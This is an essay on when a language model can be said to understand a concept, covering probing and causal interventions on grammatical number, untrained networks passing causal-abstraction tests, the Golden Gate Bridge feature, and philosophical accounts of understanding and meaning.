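# When does a model understand a concept? Criteria beyond reading it out and intervening on it

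## Reading and changing a concept inside a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. Researchers can often read a concept out of a network's internal states and change what the network does by altering those states. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades about what it takes to understand something and whether a machine could do it. Both lines of work bear on what more would justify saying that a model understands a concept, once researchers can read the concept out and change the model's behaviour by altering it.

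A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. It adjusts them slightly after each example, in whatever direction would have reduced the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as a network trained in this way to predict text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn every token into a long list of numbers and revise the list layer by layer, drawing on the other tokens in the text. A network's activations at a given layer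 are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and that predicts missing words rather than next ones, has 768 activations for each token at each layer.

Grammatical number is a convenient test because linguists agree on the right answers. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor. To test a language model, an experimenter gives it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that early language models did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors, while BERT later performed almost perfectly. So BERT isn't just making the verb agree with the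 nearest noun, which is a heuristic, or local rule that works only in some cases. But its performance doesn't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to the subject being plural.

### What a probe establishes

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. To probe for grammatical number, they run many sentences through the model, record the activations, and label each record "singular" or "plural" according to the sentence's subject. They fit the classifier to some of these records and test it on sentences not used in training. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If it succeeds, a flat boundary in the space of possible activations separates the singular sentences from the plural ones, and the property is linearly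 decodable. A property is decodable if some probe, linear or not, can read it.

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. Probes on the memory of its upper layer identified the subject's grammatical number correctly 91% of the time in sentences where the model later preferred the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. In the failed sentences, the errors often began at the subject itself, before any attractor had appeared. This correlation between the probes' accuracy and the model's success is stronger evidence than decodability alone, but it doesn't establish causation.

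A good probe can mislead in two ways. First, it may find information that the network carries but doesn't use to produce its output, much as a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand although nothing in the hand uses the age. Millière cites experiments in which removing a linguistic property from a model's activations did not always have a large effect on the model's performance, even when the property could be decoded accurately. Second, the probe may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. A powerful classifier with plenty of labelled examples may memorise them or piece the answer together from unrelated cues. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy is little evidence about the model. Linear probes are less able to learn the answer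 themselves, which is one reason to prefer them. At best, a probe establishes that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

### What an intervention adds

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers make an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations during processing, and see how the output changes. The clearest result on number comes from Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the main verb blanked out, and counted how often it preferred the correct choice between "is" and "are".

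Their procedure starts from a linear probe. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, **b₁**, along which singular and plural sentences differ. The experimenters remove that direction from the data, train a fresh probe on what is left to get a second direction **b₂** at right angles to it, and carry on until they have a small set of *k* directions. For any list of activations **h**, let λⱼ be its coordinate along **bⱼ**. The intervention replaces **h** with

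**h′** = **h** − α(λ₁**b₁** + λ₂**b₂** + … + λₖ**bₖ**)

Setting α = 1 makes every number coordinate zero, which erases the information. Setting α = 2 flips each coordinate's sign but keeps its size, so the rest of the network should treat a singular subject as plural. Larger values push the coordinates further in the same direction. Erasure should bring accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level, whereas reversal should drive it towards zero.

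When Hao and Linzen applied the change to every word position at BERT's eighth layer, with eight directions and α = 5, the model went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect, a higher error rate than guessing would produce. To check for side effects, they applied the same change to words other than nouns and verbs. It did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, while a change along eight random directions made its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, 52.8 times worse on average. Results were similar in 25 other versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. This is causal efficacy, meaning that changing an internal state changes the behaviour in the way we would predict from the state's supposed content.

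The result has limits. All the sentences followed one template, and with α = 5 each number coordinate ends up at four times its original size with the opposite sign, a value the network may rarely reach on its own. The information is also stored in more than one place. Changing only the subject's own activations at layer eight left BERT 57.5% correct, because some sentences contain a second verb that also indicates the subject's number. Still, the effect is far larger than in earlier experiments. Giulianelli and colleagues had raised their model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% by shifting its memory towards the correct number just after the subject.

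Later work extended the finding to larger models and other languages, showing that what these models have learned about grammatical number is more than a list of English word forms. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features, each a direction in activation space that responds to one property or thing. In two models of eight billion weights, they found features for plural that respond in many languages. Setting one of these features during translation often changed the number in the output while leaving gender and tense alone. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained an intervention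 on a single direction in one language, then applied it in others. Across four models, the intervention also worked in the others, more strongly between grammatically similar languages, and clearly better than in a control that paired the same subjects with arbitrary words such as "dog" and "run".

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), the newest study of this case, shows that an intervention can succeed and still mislead. The researchers found a feature in a small model, Pythia-70m, that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they switched it on. But when they measured the feature without intervening, in sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", it followed the noun inside the clause and ignored the main subject, so the model was not using it for long-distance agreement. They now require a feature's ordinary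 values to separate singular from plural subjects before they conclude that the model uses it for agreement. They also found that Pythia-70m and two larger models mark plural nouns and treat singular as mostly the default, so removing the plural features yields singular verbs. The models' concept of number may therefore differ from the researchers' concept, which comes from grammar and treats singular and plural as two equal values.

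A careful intervention, combined with a check of the model's normal operation, supports the claim that the model uses the information. This evidence is weaker when researchers have more freedom in matching the model's internal states to concepts, because with enough freedom even an untrained network can pass a causal test.

### A system, a target and an account of understanding

If a model passes both tests, some people would say that it understands grammatical number, in a modest way. Others would require more, such as an internal state that can represent the number incorrectly. People can disagree about this even when they agree on every measurement. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for locating the disagreement. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and recommends that anyone who makes a claim about understanding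 specify both. The system could be a whole class of networks, one trained network with frozen weights, that network with internet access, or a network and its human user together. In Hao and Linzen's experiment, the system is a particular trained BERT and the target is the agreement of "is" and "are" with a third-person subject. The experiment gives little support to the claim that "language models understand plurality", which involves a much broader system and target.

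On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal structure, while on an ability-based account it consists in being able to do the right range of things. Hybrids are also possible. Probes and interventions bear most directly on the model-based account. A standard worry about that account is that a structure with no effect on behaviour would hardly amount to understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation although a study of their brain reveals information that corresponds to the law. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands it. An intervention addresses this worry by showing that the structure affects behaviour, but the effect may still be too limited to count as understanding, since a person might apply Newton's law correctly to apples and nothing else.

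Either account can also include requirements about causal history or conscious experience. Under a causal-history requirement, an image classifier that outputs "class 949" has a category for strawberries because its training pictures showed strawberries. Critics of language models often appeal to a requirement of this kind, arguing that a system trained only on text lacks the right contact with what the text describes. Requiring conscious experience has some appeal for concepts such as love or grief. Neither requirement seems to matter much for subject-verb agreement. Agreement is a feature of text, so a model trained on text has had direct contact with it, and few people would hold that one must feel something to grasp the plural. The requirements would matter more for strawberries or anxiety.

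### The look-up table and the formula

Chen and colleagues test each account on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observations and returns the entry for that time. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared; for two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The measurements reflect air resistance, which the formula leaves out, so on one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

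Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark favours LOOK-UP because she takes performance to be at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode favours EQUATION because he takes the score to be only a sign of understanding. He thinks it is misleading here, since EQUATION contains how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP contains only instances. More test scores of the same kind will not settle the disagreement. If performance constitutes understanding, then doing better on the right tests is understanding more. If performance is only evidence, a score is usually informative, but a program can understand something and still score badly, and anyone who can examine the program directly can correct a conclusion drawn from its score.

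An ability-based theorist who counts success on new cases can prefer EQUATION for a different reason from Dr Decode's, without looking inside either program. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries for two and three seconds, and someone wants the distance for two and a half. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing. But an ability extends beyond any finite set of tests, so the theorist still has to decide how broad that ability is. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, should we credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only those in a vacuum? Looking inside the program can help decide this, which is one reason researchers who care mainly about performance also study mechanisms.

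Requiring a causal history as well makes the comparison less one-sided. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, it has a direct connection to things falling through air, though it would then understand only these falls, not gravity. Requiring conscious experience does not obviously distinguish the programs.

EQUATION's formula is also, strictly speaking, false for anything that falls through air. Some philosophers hold that such idealisations, like the frictionless plane, help us understand things even though they are not true. Others reply that the help comes from what is accurate in them. On the first view, a model's internal structure could depart from the facts and still support understanding, as long as it left out the right things.

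### Two cases that any criterion must handle

EQUATION and LOOK-UP eventually give different answers. Two older thought experiments consider cases without such a difference. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching one batch of symbols with another. By following the rules, he sends out suitable replies to the messages coming in. He still understands no Chinese, and he holds that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think.

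The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists half a dozen standard replies, two of which closely fit the framework of Chen and colleagues. The systems reply chooses a different system to assess: the man is only a part, and the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. The robot reply adds cameras and limbs, which causally connect the system to the world. Searle accepted neither reply. The main difficulty in applying a criterion of understanding to the room is that the story includes almost no detail about the rulebook. It might be a list of ready-made answers, or it might encode a grammar and a detailed picture of whatever the conversation is about. A model-based theorist will think that whether the room understands depends on which of these the rulebook contains, while Searle will think the contents are irrelevant.

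In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a machine that holds a vast store of possible conversations and replies to each input by finding a match. He uses it to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Two systems could behave identically on every actual and possible input and yet differ in the processing that produces their behaviour. Asking for the distance at two and a half seconds exposed a gap in LOOK-UP's table, but no such test works against Block's machine, because its table has no gaps. An ability-based theorist must either grant that the machine understands or find fault with its abilities. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, takes the second option and locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

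Actual language models differ from Block's machine. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. Models may still mostly fill in between examples they have seen, a milder suspicion supported by cases in which a superficial change of wording makes a model's performance collapse. Block's machine is the extreme case, and it is useful because it makes anyone proposing a criterion for understanding explain whether the problem with stored answers is that they run out or that they are stored at all.

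According to Chen and colleagues, the philosopher James Woodward holds that "grasping" something or "seeing how it hangs together" comes down to being able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" EQUATION makes such questions easy to answer. If the object falls for twice as long, it falls four times as far. On the Moon, where *g* is about a sixth of its value on Earth, it falls about a sixth as far in the same time. A user of LOOK-UP would need new measurements.

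A language model that switches from "are" to "is" when "key" replaces "keys" answers one small "what if" question. Hao and Linzen's intervention shows what BERT would have done had its activations been different, which improves the researchers' understanding of BERT and lets them answer a different "what if" question. To meet Woodward's criterion, the model itself must get number right as the sentence changes, including when the changes are of kinds it has not met before. If only the answers count, Block's machine would also meet the criterion, since its store would include replies to every such question. But such a store is possible only in principle. In any domain too large to list, a system that anyone could build must answer new "what if" questions some other way.

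## Untrained networks that pass the causal test

Probes and interventions both rely on a rule that connects a network's activations with a concept, and researchers usually train this rule until it fits well. A powerful enough rule can supply the concept itself, so researchers can wrongly credit the network with it. Researchers recognised this problem in probes several years before they showed how badly it can affect causal tests.

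### Probes that learn arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned checking probes against random labels into a standard comparison. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "run" might have label 17 wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word from its activations and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

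Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right but also 92.8% of the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the same kind of probe did slightly better with arbitrary answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity in part-of-speech tagging, because accuracy on the arbitrary labels fell to 80.6% while accuracy on the real labels was still 97.2%.

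Strong probes can do this because activations tend to preserve the input. If the activations retain all the information in the sentence, a flexible probe with enough training examples can learn to compute any property of the sentence, including those the network itself doesn't compute.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise selectivity on the grounds that the control task is too unlike language. A word's part of speech can depend on its context, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the same probes read an untrained network. The control score therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations, and low selectivity is not always due to the probe. *Understanding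 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses a control that resembles the real task more closely. It studies a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. One probe learns to predict the states that the commands actually produce, and another learns to predict the states they would produce if they had different meanings. If the altered meanings are at least as easy for a probe to learn, a higher score on the real ones must come from the model. Researchers must be able to specify the altered meanings, which is possible for a toy programming language but, as Jin and Rinard acknowledge, may not be for parts of speech.

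### Swapping activations between two inputs

Interventions seem to avoid the problem, because a probe that has only memorised labels gives no obvious way to control the network's output. The most developed version of the causal test is causal abstraction, which checks whether a network carries out a particular high-level algorithm, a short procedure with named intermediate variables.

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs contain equal objects or neither does. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D both get "yes", while A, B, C, C gets "no". The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, whether the first pair is equal and whether the second is, and answers "yes" if they have the same value.

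To test whether a network works this way, researchers choose a map that matches each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then rerun the base with the activations for one variable replaced by those from the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gives about 50%.

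Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. Each object is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four activations:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let a = h₁ + h₂, which is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and let b = h₃ + h₄ for the second pair. The remaining layers compute

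y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and the answer is "yes" when y is 0. The map matches the variable for the first pair to h₁ and h₂ together, and reads it as "equal" when these two activations are the same. Now take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source, and copy h₁ and h₂ across.

| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
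| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base after the swap | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm also predicts "yes", because after the swap it treats both pairs as unequal. The network answers "no" to each input on its own, so it could not have produced this "yes" by repeating either result. A worse map, such as one that matched the variable to h₁ alone, would fail. If the source were 0, 1, 0, 0, h₁ would be 0 in both the source and the base, so the swap would change nothing and the network would still answer "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes".

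In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore rotate the axes of activation space before each swap and rotate them back afterwards (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). They train the rotation to make the swaps succeed and leave the network's weights unchanged. In a three-layer network that had learned the equality task, the two-variable algorithm scored 100% at the first layer, compared with 73% for the best match between variables and groups of individual neurons. A rival algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first object scored about 50%. The test therefore distinguished between the algorithms when rotations were the only maps allowed.

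### Any algorithm on any network

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit such as linearity, the test becomes trivial. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under the assumptions below, some map gives the algorithm perfect interchange intervention accuracy on that network. The map must be reversible, because researchers have to turn the swapped values back into activations, but it can be arbitrarily complicated.

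- The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables, in the right order of layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
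- The network gets every input right.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly map different inputs to different activations. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Some language models may be unable to rank certain words as most likely, which would violate the third condition, but this seems rare in practice.

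The proof constructs a map that carries out the algorithm's computation. Suppose a network solves the equality task for objects 0 and 1 and produces different activations for each of the sixteen inputs. Each input can be read as a binary number, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is input 13 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is input 8. The map can recode the activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the input. Any one of these coordinates can then serve as the variable for the first pair, since the input's number determines whether its first pair is equal.

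The intervention copies that coordinate from input 8 into the run on input 13. The result has one coordinate from input 8 and the rest from input 13, a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can send it back to any activations not already in use. The algorithm's answer for this combination is "yes", so the map sends it to activations that make the network answer "yes". There are infinitely many of these, so the map can assign different activations to each combination and remain reversible.

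The network never compares two objects during the swap. It only converts the activations it receives into an answer that whoever built the map has already worked out. If anything tracks whether the first pair is equal, it is the network and the map together, which is a different system from the one the researchers set out to study.

### Perfect scores without training

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. It also assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues investigated both gaps experimentally, using reversible neural networks as their non-linear maps.

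They began with the equality task and a trained three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy for the two-variable algorithm fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the drop that had seemed to show where the network stores its variables disappeared. They then tried an untrained network with random weights, which could not do the task at all, and their most complex map still scored over 80%.

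Non-linear maps did not work for the algorithm that copies the first object, which stayed near 50% even on the trained network. A map fitted to only 1,000 examples reached 99% on those examples, which suggests that the maps were too small for the complicated function in the proof.

The results for language models were more extreme. In the indirect object task, a model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm reached about 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of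 every size. In the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start, although the model began to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps.

### How simple must the map be?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Evidence for this remedy comes from networks trained to use a chosen algorithm. Let p, q and r each state that a certain pair of objects is equal. The formulas "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always agree, but they have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first formula's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second formula's variables there. With linear maps, the correct algorithm scored perfectly at that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms had perfect or nearly perfect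 scores in both networks.

This remedy assumes that networks store the relevant concepts linearly, and sometimes they do not. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts often behave approximately like directions in activation space, but seldom exactly. A linear map can also be too flexible if the network is large enough. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried their rotations on untrained networks, accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input. This is less of a concern for Hao and Linzen's intervention on BERT, because it uses only eight directions out of 768.

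Researchers could instead allow any map but report how complex it had to be. In the largest Pythia model, maps of one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only at the end. So the simplest map that works seems to reflect what the network has learned. But this approach requires weighing simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether a linear map with 95% accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 100%, and they point out that researchers never settled the same dispute about probes.

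Testing the map on new cases avoids having to choose its form in advance. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. The maps' earlier success on the untrained model had probably depended on recognising particular names.

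Geiger, Harding and Icard reach a compatible view from philosophy. Philosophers have long worried that nearly everything implements nearly every computation if all it takes is some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A mapping that must be refitted for each new set of names predicts very little. Even a mapping that generalises may not show which part of the network represents which variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can remain unknown even when a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention.

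Testing on new cases seems the most promising of these remedies, because it distinguished a trained model from an untrained one without assuming that concepts are linear. But the evidence comes from one task and one size of model, and much depends on what counts as new. In the equality task, the test objects were also new, and the untrained network still scored over 80%. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, a control comparable to training a probe on arbitrary labels, would have revealed the problem in both tasks.

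## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: functional role and error

Researchers who probe for grammatical number, or match a network to an algorithm, choose the concept before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into features without using labels, and researchers name the features afterwards. The best-known feature found this way concerns the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic had released two months earlier, and reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

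They trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on the activations halfway through the model. For a list of activations **x**, the strength of feature *i* is

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **wᵢ** · **x** + bᵢ)

which is a weighted sum plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild **x** by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises the total strength, so that on average fewer than 300 features are active for any token. A single feature is therefore about as simple as a linear probe, and it lacks the flexibility that let non-linear maps succeed on untrained networks. But the researchers still had plenty of features to choose from. About 65% of the 34 million were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million.

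### What activates the feature and what it changes

The passages that activate the feature most strongly are essentially all references to the bridge. Pictures of the bridge activate it too, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text. They also tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. Later work has found features with a similar range. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites one for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

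A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. Templeton and colleagues therefore measured its specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high, but weaker ones were less specific, and some came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, because unbiased samples of text about a concept are hard to produce.

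*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by another interpretability researcher, objects to the feature's name. By the original scoring, a passage that activates the feature at its median strength is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimates from the published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of activations. Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much and point out that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. This defence is reasonable, but it means only strong activity in the feature could count as a concept of the bridge.

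To test the feature's effect, the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model usually answers that it has none. With the feature amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. For 24 hours, the public could talk to an amplified version, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which kept bringing conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

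The feature passes both standard tests, at least when it is strongly active. Researchers can read the bridge out of the model, and changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the feature's name. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, still considers "feature" a more neutral word than "concept", though he allows that many features may correspond to concepts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it responds to. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation, here a direction in activation space, and the second its content, here supposedly the Golden Gate Bridge.

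Correlation with the bridge seems too little to make the direction *about* the bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz note, a sceptic can argue that any system that predicts text well will contain internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Philosophers who want more than correlation have mostly appealed either to a state's role among other states or to its capacity to be wrong.

### Meaning as a role among other states

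Functionalism is the view that a state's functional role makes it the kind of mental state it is. This role consists of what typically causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing and a wish for relief. On this view, it doesn't matter what a system is made of, so an artificial network could in principle have mental states.

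Functional role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, applies the same idea to content, holding that a state means what it does because of the role it plays. Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Christopher Peacocke developed versions of this view in the 1980s and early 1990s. Harman counted a concept's role in perception and action as well as in inference, so the role includes connections to the outside world. Block separated the part of the role inside the head from the concept's relation to what it refers to. Peacocke defined each concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess the concept "and", for instance, a thinker must find the inference from "A and B" to "A" compelling.

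If the feature plays the role of a concept of the bridge, it should lead the model to infer that the bridge is in San Francisco and that cars cross it, and to reject the idea that it can hold a conversation. When the feature was amplified to ten times its maximum, the model correctly connected the bridge to orange paint, towers and cables, but it also accepted that a bridge was answering questions. The feature never reaches that level on its own, so this mistake is weak evidence about its normal role. But it does show that a feature can put the model on the right topic and still be far from playing the concept's role.

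Templeton and colleagues documented a fuller role for another feature in the same model, which responds to computer functions that add numbers. It is active on the name of a function that adds and on the name of a function that calls one that adds, but not on the name of a function that calls one that multiplies. When the researchers amplified the feature while the model was reading code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. Both the feature's causes and its effects fit addition in detail, and the wrong answer is the specific one we would expect from a feature that represents addition.

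### Learning roles from text

Many critics hold that a model trained only on text cannot acquire meanings, whatever roles its states play. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land. It learns to use the word "coconut" correctly but couldn't pick out a coconut. The octopus lacks reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for.

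Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes that reference determines meaning. Some meaningful terms have no clear referent, such as "justice", and others cannot have one, such as "perpetual motion machine". Even a term for an ordinary object can apply to cases nobody has considered in advance. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, larger than a house, or made by ants out of pheromones. We recognise each of them as a stamp because it is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards were introduced, we knew at once that they could pay for stamps. On this view, the links to payment, letters and delivery are the core of the concept.

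They also use an example from physics, which they take from Block. The equation *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it could say little about what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that a model could learn such roles from text, because people's use of concepts in thinking leaves traces of those roles in what they write. They compare this with working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also cite mathematical results showing that an observer can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one dimension. These comparisons establish only that learning roles from text is possible. Whether a particular model has done so is an empirical question, and they hold that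 its architecture and training data can't settle it, because what matters is how its internal states relate to each other.

Colour words provide some evidence. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 sixty examples that paired colour names with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yetman (2025) reports in *Representation in large language models* that all the examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated all the colours, so that every name had the wrong numbers but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, with 36%.

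This result is hard to explain by memorised pairs of names and codes, which the rotation made useless, so it supports the claim that the model had learned how colours relate. But if the model does equally well with true and rotated codes, the relations between its colour concepts do not determine which codes belong to which colours, so the sixty examples had to supply that information.

### Where roles fall short

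The same limit appears in logic, where roles are simplest. Piantadosi and Hill write that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts correctly with the symbols for true and false. Suppose a machine has two values, @ and %, and an operation # that gives @ when both inputs are @, and % otherwise. If @ is true and % is false, # means "and". If @ is false and % is true, the result is false only when both inputs are false, so # means "or". The machine's internal relations fit both readings, even if we add an operation for "not", because "not" swaps the two values either way.

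We could settle the matter by connecting the machine to something outside it, for example by making a sensor produce @, the machine's "yes", whenever a door is open. Millière and Buckner point out that Block's own version of the theory required a conceptual role to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Claude 3 Sonnet comes somewhat closer to meeting this requirement than a pure text model, since it accepts images and the bridge feature responds to them. A model that controls software tools also has outputs that do more than continue a text. Whether such links are enough depends on why Block's requirement matters. If they only have to rule out rival interpretations, a modest number may be enough.

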